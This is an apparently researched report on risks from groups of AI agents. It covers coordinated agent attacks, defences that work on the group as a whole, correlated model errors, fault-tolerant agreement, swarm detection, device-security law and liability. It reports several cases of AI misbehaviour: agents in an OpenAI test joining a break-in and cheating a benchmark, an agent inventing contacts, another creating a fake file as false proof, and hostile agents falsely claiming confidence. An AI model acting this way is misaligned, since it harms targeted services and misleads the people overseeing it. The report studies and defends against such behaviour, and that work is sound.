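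The investigators' figures suggest a looser organisation than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The most prominent coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. The agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. Even so, once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined it. This may have been a cascade, in which each new participant encouraged others, but the agents also shared a model and a goal, so many of them might have made the same choice without encouragement.

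Apart from this case, there is little evidence of division of labour outside simulations, and the conditions here were unusual. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The three investigators also spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators warn that the AI agents doing the analysis made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

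The attack counts as a collective attack only if one agent could not have done the same damage alone. It plausibly could not have, but the milestones that Wijk and colleagues list mostly concern the attempts to cheat the benchmark, not the break-in. Their judgement about what a lone agent could have achieved is also an estimate, because nobody ran the comparison. A fair comparison would give a single agent, in a sealed copy of the same environment, as much computing time as the whole group used.

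## Defences that work on the group as a whole

A limit on each machine is easy to set, but a group can overload a service even when every member obeys it. Suppose a service can answer 2,000 requests a second and allows each visitor at most 10. If 1,000 AI agents each send 5, they all stay within the limit but together send 5,000 requests a second. A stricter limit becomes impractical as the group grows. For 10,000 agents, it would have to be one request every five seconds, which is too slow for an agent that needs several requests to load a single page.

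Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026) ran into this effect while studying something else in *SwarmReconGuard*. Their simulated clients sent only three requests each. With 10 clients, 95% of requests typically got a reply within 7.5 milliseconds. With 1,000 clients, the small test service reached its limit and the figure rose to 2.78 seconds. At 10,000 clients, response times differed by only about 1.3% between hostile and innocent crowds.

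### Limiting the total

The obvious remedy, a limit on total traffic, protects the server more than the people who use it. Suppose the service accepts 1,800 requests a second, whoever sends them, and rejects the rest. By the queueing formula from the botnet example, *T* = 1/(μ − λ), the mean response time then stays at about 5 milliseconds however many requests arrive. But if 500 ordinary requests a second arrive alongside the agents' 5,000, the service accepts only about a third of the requests from ordinary visitors and agents alike. An attacker who wanted to shut ordinary visitors out would have largely succeeded.

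Reserving capacity works better. If the service sets aside 500 of its 1,800 places for existing customers, they all get through and the agents compete for the other 1,300. But the operator has to be able to recognise its customers, and the reserved places go unused when those customers stay away.

Counting the total is also difficult. A large service has many entry points, and if each one gets a fixed share of the limit, one may reject requests while the others are idle. A single shared counter avoids this, but every entry point then depends on it, which creates a new source of common-cause failure.

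### Delays and pauses

Random delays can lower a peak in requests by spreading them out. If 20,000 agents want to check a price at exactly nine o'clock, and each first waits a random time of up to 20 seconds, the service receives about 1,000 requests a second instead of 20,000 at once. The waits have to differ, because if every agent waits 20 seconds, the same peak arrives 20 seconds later. Delays don't help when the load is permanently too high, since requests pile up faster than the service can clear them. Each owner also waits an extra ten seconds on average, and anyone whose agent skips the wait gets ahead of the rest.

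Delays can stop something from spreading only if they slow its spread more than its removal. In Gu and colleagues' model, a harmful image persists only if β, the chance of passing it on, is more than twice γ, the chance of losing it. Slowing both equally only postpones the outcome. If agents delay new images but discard old ones at the usual pace, β falls relative to γ. With γ at 0.1, β would have to drop from 0.8 to below 0.2 for the image to die out.

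A delay in the wrong place makes things worse, as late braking does in dense traffic. It makes sense to slow an agent's reaction to unconfirmed news, but not its reaction to a hazard.

Pausing the whole group at once helps if stopping is harmless and something useful can happen in the meantime. The five-second trading halt of 2010 met both conditions, because traders could safely wait and new buying orders could collect. When the robotaxis in Wuhan stopped together, stopping caused the harm. Whether AI agents can all stop safely depends on their job, so a pause would be safe for agents that compare prices but not for those that relay emergency calls. An operator who is unsure could pause a tenth of the group first and see what happens.

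Restarting paused agents also needs care, because their saved-up requests can overload a service. Suppose 1,000 agents normally send one request a second each to a service that can handle 2,000. If they pause for a minute and save up their requests, 60,000 arrive when they resume, and the service needs another minute to clear the backlog. Restarting the agents in small batches, or telling them to discard outdated requests, avoids the surge.

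### Separate networks and different models

Compartmentalisation limits how far a single failure can spread, which is why Vivek and colleagues proposed twenty separate networks for connected cars. It doesn't make failures rarer. If a network has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, a city with one network has a failure every ten years on average. With twenty independent networks, at least one fails in 88% of years (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the average share of cars affected each year is still 10%. Compartments are worth having when harm rises steeply above a threshold, as it does when a city's roads become impassable. Losses from password theft just add up, so compartments would make them steadier from year to year but no smaller on average.

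The protection also depends on the networks failing independently. If two networks each fail with probability 0.1, independently, both fail with probability 0.01. Now suppose they also share a flaw, such as a bug in common software, that has a probability of 0.05 of bringing both down. The probability that both fail becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 0.06, six times as high. Adding a third network with the same flaw would reduce the chance of a total failure only to 0.051. Halving the risk from the shared flaw would reduce it to 0.035 with just two networks.

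Using models from different companies is the natural way to keep AI agents from sharing a flaw, but those models may still fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same as shared failures.

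Chen also used the correlations between each pair of models' errors to estimate how often all the models would fail together, and got only 2.3%. Tests of pairs can therefore understate how often a whole group fails together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth roughly

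*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ = 0.391, the nine were worth 2.2, and any number of similar judges would be worth at most 2.6. On one set of sentences the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. On another it scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%, so diversity can have a real cost when weaker models outvote a stronger one. (Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.)

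Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Diversity may therefore shrink as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

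Using different models still helps. Kohli's judges were each wrong on about a third of the first set of sentences, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%. Nine identical copies of a typical judge would all have been wrong on about a third. These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how often a single attack would work on every model.

### Agreement despite faulty members

Byzantine fault tolerance is a way for a group to reach agreement even if some members are faulty or hostile. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In the paper's example, generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger and must agree whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors. Agreement is hard because a traitor can tell different generals different things, as a faulty computer can.

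Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander orders one of two lieutenants to attack, but the other lieutenant says the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is the traitor. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what the commander ordered, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still have two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor and gives different orders, the lieutenants all compare the same three reports and so reach the same decision.

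In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to tolerate *m* faulty ones, so 10 members can tolerate 3. This limit disappears if members can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge. Tolerating faulty members also takes a great deal of communication. With 10 members, up to 3 of them faulty, the last round of the original method alone can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to deliver one order, though later protocols are more efficient.

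If faulty members only stop responding, 2*f* + 1 members are enough to tolerate *f* failures, so a group of seven can tolerate three. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this smaller number to language models by treating their mistakes like crashes. That saves money, but unlike a crashed machine, a mistaken model still votes. If a reliable program counts the votes, a group of seven can still reach the right answer when three models are wrong, but not when four make the same mistake.

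The same problem affects the stricter rule. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that the classical approach assumes independent failures, which is unsafe when the members share a model family. Lamport and colleagues' proof assumes only that no more than *m* members are faulty, but independence makes this a reasonable expectation. If each of 10 agents independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that more than 3 fail is about one in a thousand. If they all run on one model and a single flaw causes every failure, all 10 fail together, so the chance is one in twenty. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of faulty agents can also grow while the system is running, because harmful content may spread from one agent to another.

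Machines can also agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues note that their method can only ensure that all working processors use the same input, even if that input is meaningless. A group of trading agents could follow it perfectly and all act on the same false tweet.

Language-model agents may also fail to agree when none of them is faulty. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to agree on one of their members' starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Most failures were stalemates, and adding a few malicious agents mainly produced more stalemates. A stalemate can itself do harm if the group controls something that has to keep running. The two models in the study were small, and the larger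 one did much better (67.4% against 15.8%), so the task may be easy for leading models.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), however, found that language models in networks of seven agents often coped with more malicious members than the classical limit allows. In most arrangements, they could handle six malicious agents out of seven on school-level maths problems. The proof still holds, because it concerns members that can't check an order for themselves. An agent that can solve the problem doesn't need to trust the others. The result should carry over to other tasks with checkable answers, but not to choices such as which of two equally good routes a fleet should take.

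Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, built this kind of checking into a defence. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, ignores a few of those that score below its own, and then revises its answer. In the tests, two of the seven agents were weak, and another was hostile and falsely claimed complete confidence. When all the agents could communicate, average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 69% to 14% with an older method that relied on agents' stated confidence, but stayed at 69.5% with the new method. Although there were only 30 of these questions, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

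This protection takes seven times as many model calls if the agents revise their answers three times. It also needs a densely connected network, so that each agent still has enough reliable neighbours after ignoring some. Compartmentalisation requires a sparsely connected one, so a designer has to decide whether the spread of a false message or a group's failure to agree is the greater danger. If the agents share a blind spot, they may all give a false answer a high score, and extra links won't help.

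### Looking for a harmful group

The defences so far don't require anyone to know whether a group is hostile. Tavakkoli and colleagues designed SwarmReconGuard to test whether a service can identify hostile groups. They focused on groups that collect sensitive information about a service through many harmless-looking requests, a danger that Hammond and colleagues had also described. A service that only limits each member's requests may never detect such a group.

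The test service imitated a city government's website on a sealed network. Crowds of 10 to 10,000 scripted clients behaved in one of eleven ways, four innocent and seven hostile. The detectors received only the requests and replies, not any communication between the clients. They processed the traffic in batches of up to 64 requests and measured features such as how much of the service the crowd had covered. The researchers trained the detectors on two of the hostile behaviours and kept the other five for testing.

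One type of detector judged each batch separately. Another kept a running total,

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ)

where *e*ₜ is positive if the latest batch looks more like an attack than like normal use, and negative if it looks more innocent. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a set level. Weak evidence can therefore add up, so if each batch contributes 0.2 and the alarm level is 5, the alarm goes off after about 25 batches. The table compares three of the ten detectors over 440 runs.

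| Detector | Familiar attacks found | New attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each batch separately | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Running total | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Running total of several combined signals | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

The first detector would have looked perfect in a test that used only familiar attacks. The running totals did better on new attacks but still missed almost four in five of them. The detector with combined signals worked much better against larger groups. It found no attacks by groups of 10 or 100, 31% of those by groups of 1,000 and 86% of those by groups of 10,000. The simpler running total didn't improve steadily with group size.

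One detector performed worse when it was given information about how the clients' requests fitted together, finding 8.2% of attacks instead of 28.9%. Tavakkoli and colleagues attribute this to the particular measures they chose, not to the general idea of using such information.

There is also a limit that no better detector can overcome. If attacks and innocent crowds are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

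½(1 + *D*)

where *D* measures how different their traffic looks, from 0 if it is identical to 1 if it never overlaps. At *D* = 0.4, even a perfect detector is right only 70% of the time, and at *D* = 0 it can only guess. Tavakkoli and colleagues conclude that services also need defences that don't depend on detection, such as stricter permissions and replies that reveal less.

The study used a single artificial service and scripts instead of AI agents. The detectors also received the start and end times of each run, whereas real traffic is continuous. The detectors only monitored traffic, so the results don't show how much harm an alarm would have prevented or how many legitimate users a response would have inconvenienced.

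### False alarms and privacy

The share of a detector's alarms that are false depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on its false-alarm rate. Suppose a service sees 100,000 crowds, of which 100 are hostile. The running-total detector, which found 36% of attacks overall and had a false-alarm rate of 1.25%, would catch 36 of them and raise about 1,250 false alarms, so 97% of its alarms would be wrong. In the experiment only about 2% were wrong, because nearly two-thirds of the runs were attacks. The detector with no false alarms may have the same problem, because zero false alarms in 160 innocent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

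A false alarm about a group can also do more damage than one about a single user. If a service sees a surge of people looking for news after an earthquake, mistakes it for an attack and blocks it, thousands of people lose access when they most need it. A milder response, such as slowing requests or giving shorter replies, does less harm when the alarm is false, but it also does less to stop a real attack.

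Group-level detection also reduces privacy. A service can enforce a personal limit by counting each user's requests, but to find a coordinated group it has to compare what different users did, and to find a slow one it has to keep those records for longer. People may then come under suspicion because they behave alike, such as patients who look up the same rare disease. If the service keeps only totals and deletes the names, the operator may still see that something is wrong but can't tell which accounts to block. SwarmReconGuard at least works without reading the agents' private messages.

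### Safer agents that cooperate less

Defences inside the agents can make them worse at cooperating. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, when no malicious agents were present, the larger model reached agreement in 75.4% of runs if the instructions didn't mention malicious agents. Warning that there might be some reduced this to 59.1%.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. The researchers sent one agent a harmful instruction and recorded whether the group caused an explosion. Some groups had general safety instructions, and others had a "vaccine", a false memory of safely handling a different harmful request. Each defence had a passive version, in which agents only refuse, and an active one, in which they also try to stop the instruction from spreading. A separate test measured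 cooperation by how often agents followed odd but harmless requests. The table shows averages over five models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented many explosions but made the agents much less cooperative. The vaccines didn't reduce cooperation on average, so the trade-off between safety and cooperation isn't inevitable. The active vaccine prevented slightly more explosions than the instructions did, which could be due to chance, but the difference in cooperation is far too large to be.

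These averages combine very different results from different models. With active instructions, one version of GPT-4o caused no explosions but followed only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The same instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe, reducing its explosion-free runs from 86.1% to 66.7%. With the passive vaccine, half of GPT-4o mini's runs still ended in an explosion, the same as without it. A company would therefore have to retest a defence whenever it changed the model.

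All five models are now old, and Peigné and colleagues tested only simple attacks and defences in one imaginary workplace. Following odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation, since an agent that questions a strange instruction may be more helpful than one that obeys it. The researchers didn't measure whether the more suspicious groups got less of their real work done.

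## Who can act when the machines have many owners

Every defence against a collective attack requires somebody to spend money or accept less speed or convenience. A company that owns all the machines makes that sacrifice and also gets much of the benefit. But when the machines have thousands of owners, the people who could prevent the harm are often not the ones who suffer it.

### Why nobody fixes the camera

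In the record flood of traffic in November 2025, each hijacked device sent only about as much data as it takes to stream half a minute of film, so most owners probably noticed nothing. The manufacturers already had their money, and the cost fell on the target and its defenders, who had no part in the original sale. Economists call this kind of cost an externality.

Suppose an attack costs its victim £50,000 and uses 100,000 cameras, so each camera accounts for 50p of the damage. If each camera joins ten such attacks before it wears out, it accounts for £5 of damage in total. Better security at £1 per camera would be well worth the money for society, but the maker would pay the £1 and save nothing. If buyers can't tell a secure camera from an insecure one, the maker would also lose sales to cheaper rivals.

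A conscientious owner can't do much either. Securing one camera out of 100,000 doesn't prevent that camera's 50p share of the damage, because an attack with power to spare succeeds without that camera. Securing cameras helps only when most of them are secure, which is a good argument for a rule that binds every maker.

Taking down a botnet's control servers doesn't change these incentives. Internet providers have a stronger motive to act, since outgoing attack traffic can slow their own networks. But they can't repair a customer's camera, and may not want to disconnect someone who has done nothing wrong. Lawmakers in Britain and the EU have focused on manufacturers instead.

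### Britain's three rules

The UK's product security regime took effect on 29 April 2024. It was the first law of its kind in the world, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). Makers of connected consumer products must use unique passwords that are hard to guess, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

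DSIT cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that attackers mainly infect such devices by cracking weak passwords or exploiting flaws in network services. The British rules deal directly with passwords. They are weaker on flaws, because makers must announce how long they will provide updates but can choose the length themselves. The trade body InterTradeIreland explains that makers also certify their own products and that the law requires no outside testing.

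There is little evidence yet of what the law has achieved. Shortly before it took effect, 52% of surveyed manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that all their products met the password rule, 58% said the same of the contact rule, and 27% of the update rule. The true figures were probably lower, because only 33 of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list took part, and some were reluctant because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. Vigilance Security Magazine reported that the testing company SafeShark checked 124 products in the week of the deadline and found that 92 (74%) broke the rules. SafeShark has a commercial interest in such results, and some products may have failed over missing information instead of a weak password. These figures are a baseline, and only repeating the same checks could show improvement.

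There is also little sign of enforcement by the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). Its list of enforcement actions from October 2025 has headings for construction products and product safety but none for the security of connected devices, though such cases could appear under another heading or end in an informal warning. In its guidance, *Regulations*, OPSS promises to be "pragmatic and proportionate" and to take account of how new the law is. Offenders may also be hard to find. DSIT's researchers found 88% of brands on online marketplaces such as Amazon, which listed so many products that the market was difficult to map.

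Botnets recruit devices worldwide, many of them in American homes, and old devices stay in use for years, so the growth of DDoS attacks since 2024 doesn't show that the law has failed. A fairer test would compare the share of infected devices in British homes before and after 2024 with the trend in a similar country without such a law.

### The EU's slower, broader law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software and is taking effect in stages. The dates of these stages come from NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) for the June step, and Ravia and Hammer's *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (2026).

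| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Member states can start approving the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act applies in full, including its security requirements for products |

In December 2026, therefore, a manufacturer has to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, but the Act doesn't yet require it to design the product securely. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) sets out the deadlines. The manufacturer must send a warning to the national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of the problem, and an initial assessment within 72 hours. For a flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Because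 the duty to report begins only when the manufacturer learns of the problem, a company that never looks for attacks will have little to report.

The reporting platform went live in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Less than three months later, it is too early to look for an effect on botnets. Many companies may not know about the duty to report. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), from the security vendor Greenbone, cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and its security project in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a larger share than the year before.

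According to NCSC Ireland, the European law will require manufacturers to deal with flaws throughout a product's working life, so it should eventually do more about them than the British law. But both laws regulate products one at a time. That approach fits the problem of botnets, because a botnet's controller first has to break into each device. It does little about many AI agents overloading a shop's website while working as their makers intended, because there may be no flaw to report or repair.

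Owners also have less incentive to restrain agents than cameras. A camera's owner gains nothing when the camera helps flood a website with traffic, but an agent's owner may get the last concert ticket by letting the agent check the ticket site every second.

### A purchasing agent in three settings

Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, sort groups of agents into three tiers by how much common authority governs them. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations share a set of rules. In open environments, there is no common authority.

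If the company governs every agent involved, the typical problem is a misunderstanding that nobody catches. In one of the report's examples, a contractor asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text, and a booking agent treats the traveller as an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The company can fix this alone by making the chatbot fill in a form and making the booking agent stop when a field is blank. It can also cap spending, log every step and test the agents together.

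People who have full control of a system may still not use it in time. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked another agent to find the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, even though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

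Now suppose the company buys server hardware in an online marketplace, where other firms' agents do the selling. It authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises halfway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the deal now involves the seller, the company can't cancel it alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The company could have prevented the overspend by making the agent check its limit again before committing. A cooling-off period would also have helped, but only the marketplace can introduce one.

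Some failures in a marketplace are visible only to its operator. If one seller cuts its price slightly, thousands of purchasing agents, each looking for the best deal, may switch to it at once. The seller then raises its price, and they all switch to the next one. Reid and colleagues suggest that the operator could delay transactions or pause trading when too many agents move together. This assumes that the operator wants stability. An operator that takes a percentage of each sale may be slow to stop the sellers' agents from keeping prices high.

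On a network with no common authority, the company's agent might find a price-comparison tool in a public directory. The tool may secretly favour one seller or collect the agent's data, and there may be nobody with the power to remove it. The agent might also trust a seller that has inflated its reputation with dozens of fake identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. The company can treat every tool and seller as untrustworthy, restrict its agent to an approved list and limit how much it can spend, but these measures make the agent less useful. Other controls, such as a way to stop a harmful tool on every platform at once, need cooperation across the whole network, which no single operator can provide.

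A company can also enter a harder setting without meaning to, because customers may start sending agents to a service built for people.

The framework helps show where a company's power ends. It doesn't show how often each failure happens, and companies still rarely connect agents to one another by design, according to the report's interviews with Australian industry. The framework also leaves out dealings between consumers' personal agents, although these may be the largest group. Meta's Muse fits none of the three settings neatly, because millions of people with competing interests give the agents their tasks but Meta runs all the agents. Meta could limit the total number of requests Muse agents send to a shop, which no marketplace could do for agents from many suppliers.

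### When no agent broke a rule

After a failure, investigators may lack a complete record, particularly if each company keeps its own logs, or they may have the record but be unable to tell which step mattered. Better logs can help with both problems. Reid and colleagues also describe a harder case, "diffuse causation", in which the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive.

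If the overloaded server can answer 2,000 requests a second and 10,000 agents each send one a second, removing any one agent would not prevent the failure. A court that asked whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent would have to answer yes for all 10,000. Courts have faced this problem before, for instance when two fires merged and burned down a house that either alone would have destroyed, and some have held each party responsible anyway. But someone whose agent sends one request a second may have done nothing wrong, whereas a person who starts a fire has usually been careless.

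Hammond and colleagues ask separately whether anyone is liable for a single agent's actions and how to divide responsibility among several. Liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. In early 2025 there was little case law on what they ought to expect. Where several parties are liable, the existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help. It lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of them, who can then seek contributions from the rest.

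If the overload cost £50,000, an equal share would be £5 per agent, too little to justify 10,000 lawsuits. Joint and several liability would let the victim recover the full amount from one owner, which seems fair for a company that ran 4,000 of the agents but harsh for somebody who ran one. It might be better to hold responsible whoever could see the total load and limit it, such as the marketplace or the agents' provider. That company would then have a reason to monitor the agents as a group, but this approach wouldn't help when no such company exists.

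Pricing software raises the same difficulty even when nothing malfunctions. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit way to communicate. If each one learned separately that price cuts don't pay, investigators looking for an agreement may not find one. Language-model agents have reached similarly high prices in simulations, though the petrol stations' programs were not agents of this kind.

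UK product liability law may change. The government has asked the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, to review it, and the law firm CMS reported that a consultation was planned for the second half of 2026. A reform that concentrated on defective products would still not cover harm caused by a group of machines that each work properly.

### Should every agent carry an identifier?

An agent identifier is a credential that links an agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. Shops could use identifiers to limit each owner's total requests, however many agents the owner runs. Reputation systems could ignore praise from a seller's own agents. Investigators could trace an action to whoever is responsible for it. Moltbook shows why identifiers are needed, since its claimed agents far outnumbered the people behind them.

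Privacy is the most serious objection. If a person's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, companies can combine records of what it bought, read and asked about. Hammond and colleagues warn that more monitoring of agents could needlessly intrude on the people they act for. Cryptography can reduce the problem by letting an agent prove, for example, that its owner has enough money without revealing the balance or the owner's name.

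But detecting a coordinated group requires some way to link its members. One compromise is to give each owner a different pseudonym at every shop. A shop could then recognise that fifty agents had the same owner, but two shops couldn't compare their customers, so they would miss an owner who sent a few agents to each of a thousand shops.

Agent credentials also face practical objections. Reid and colleagues point out that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began to issue free security certificates automatically. People who run agents on their own computers have no obvious issuer, and attackers won't register voluntarily. Issuers also need a reliable way to cancel a credential. They can make credentials expire quickly, but this works badly for agents that run for months. And if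 someone hijacks or misleads a registered agent, its identifier remains valid and points to an innocent owner.

Identifiers also can't settle who was at fault in a case of diffuse causation. They only show who took part.

The case for identifying agents is strongest where an agent spends money or makes a binding commitment, because the other party already needs to know that somebody will pay. This is starting to happen. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Requiring identification to read a public web page would reduce privacy much more and give less protection, since a site can limit anonymous visitors as a group.

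### Who tests the group?

Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that, to their knowledge, security testing of the most advanced models covered "only individual systems". Researchers have since tested many groups of agents, including in the experiments on conventions, team structure and fraud. It is less clear whether developers routinely use group tests when deciding whether to release a model. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed methods and standards for evaluating groups as an open problem. They found that existing methods relied on simplified simulations, though several projects were building shared environments where agents from different organisations could compete and cooperate. The most revealing group test that summer happened by accident, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found one another.

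The number of possible groups is one obstacle to testing. Ten models can form 715 different groups of four if a model may appear more than once. Because agents don't behave identically each time, a tester might want 100 runs of each group, or 71,500 runs for a single task. The results can also go out of date as agents adapt or new ones arrive. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a sealed environment and adding complexity gradually. Testers can also introduce faults, such as a missing agent or a corrupted message, to see whether the group contains the damage or spreads it.

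Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. A developer can test a group of its own agents, but it can't know how they will behave with a competitor's agents unless the competitor takes part. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests through their AI safety institutes. They also propose public records of which products depend on which models and data. From these, testers could at least see which supposedly independent agents might fail together.

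The EU's AI Act, which Hammond and colleagues cite as a law that draws on evaluations, places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate each model and test it against attack. These duties could cover group tests, because a risk that appears when copies interact is arguably a risk of the model. But the Act doesn't clearly require such tests, and a provider that tested only single copies could argue that it had complied. The device-security laws don't require group tests.

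A marketplace can make joint testing a condition of entry for companies, as Reid and colleagues propose. It can do this without waiting for legislation, but nobody can set such a condition for the open internet.
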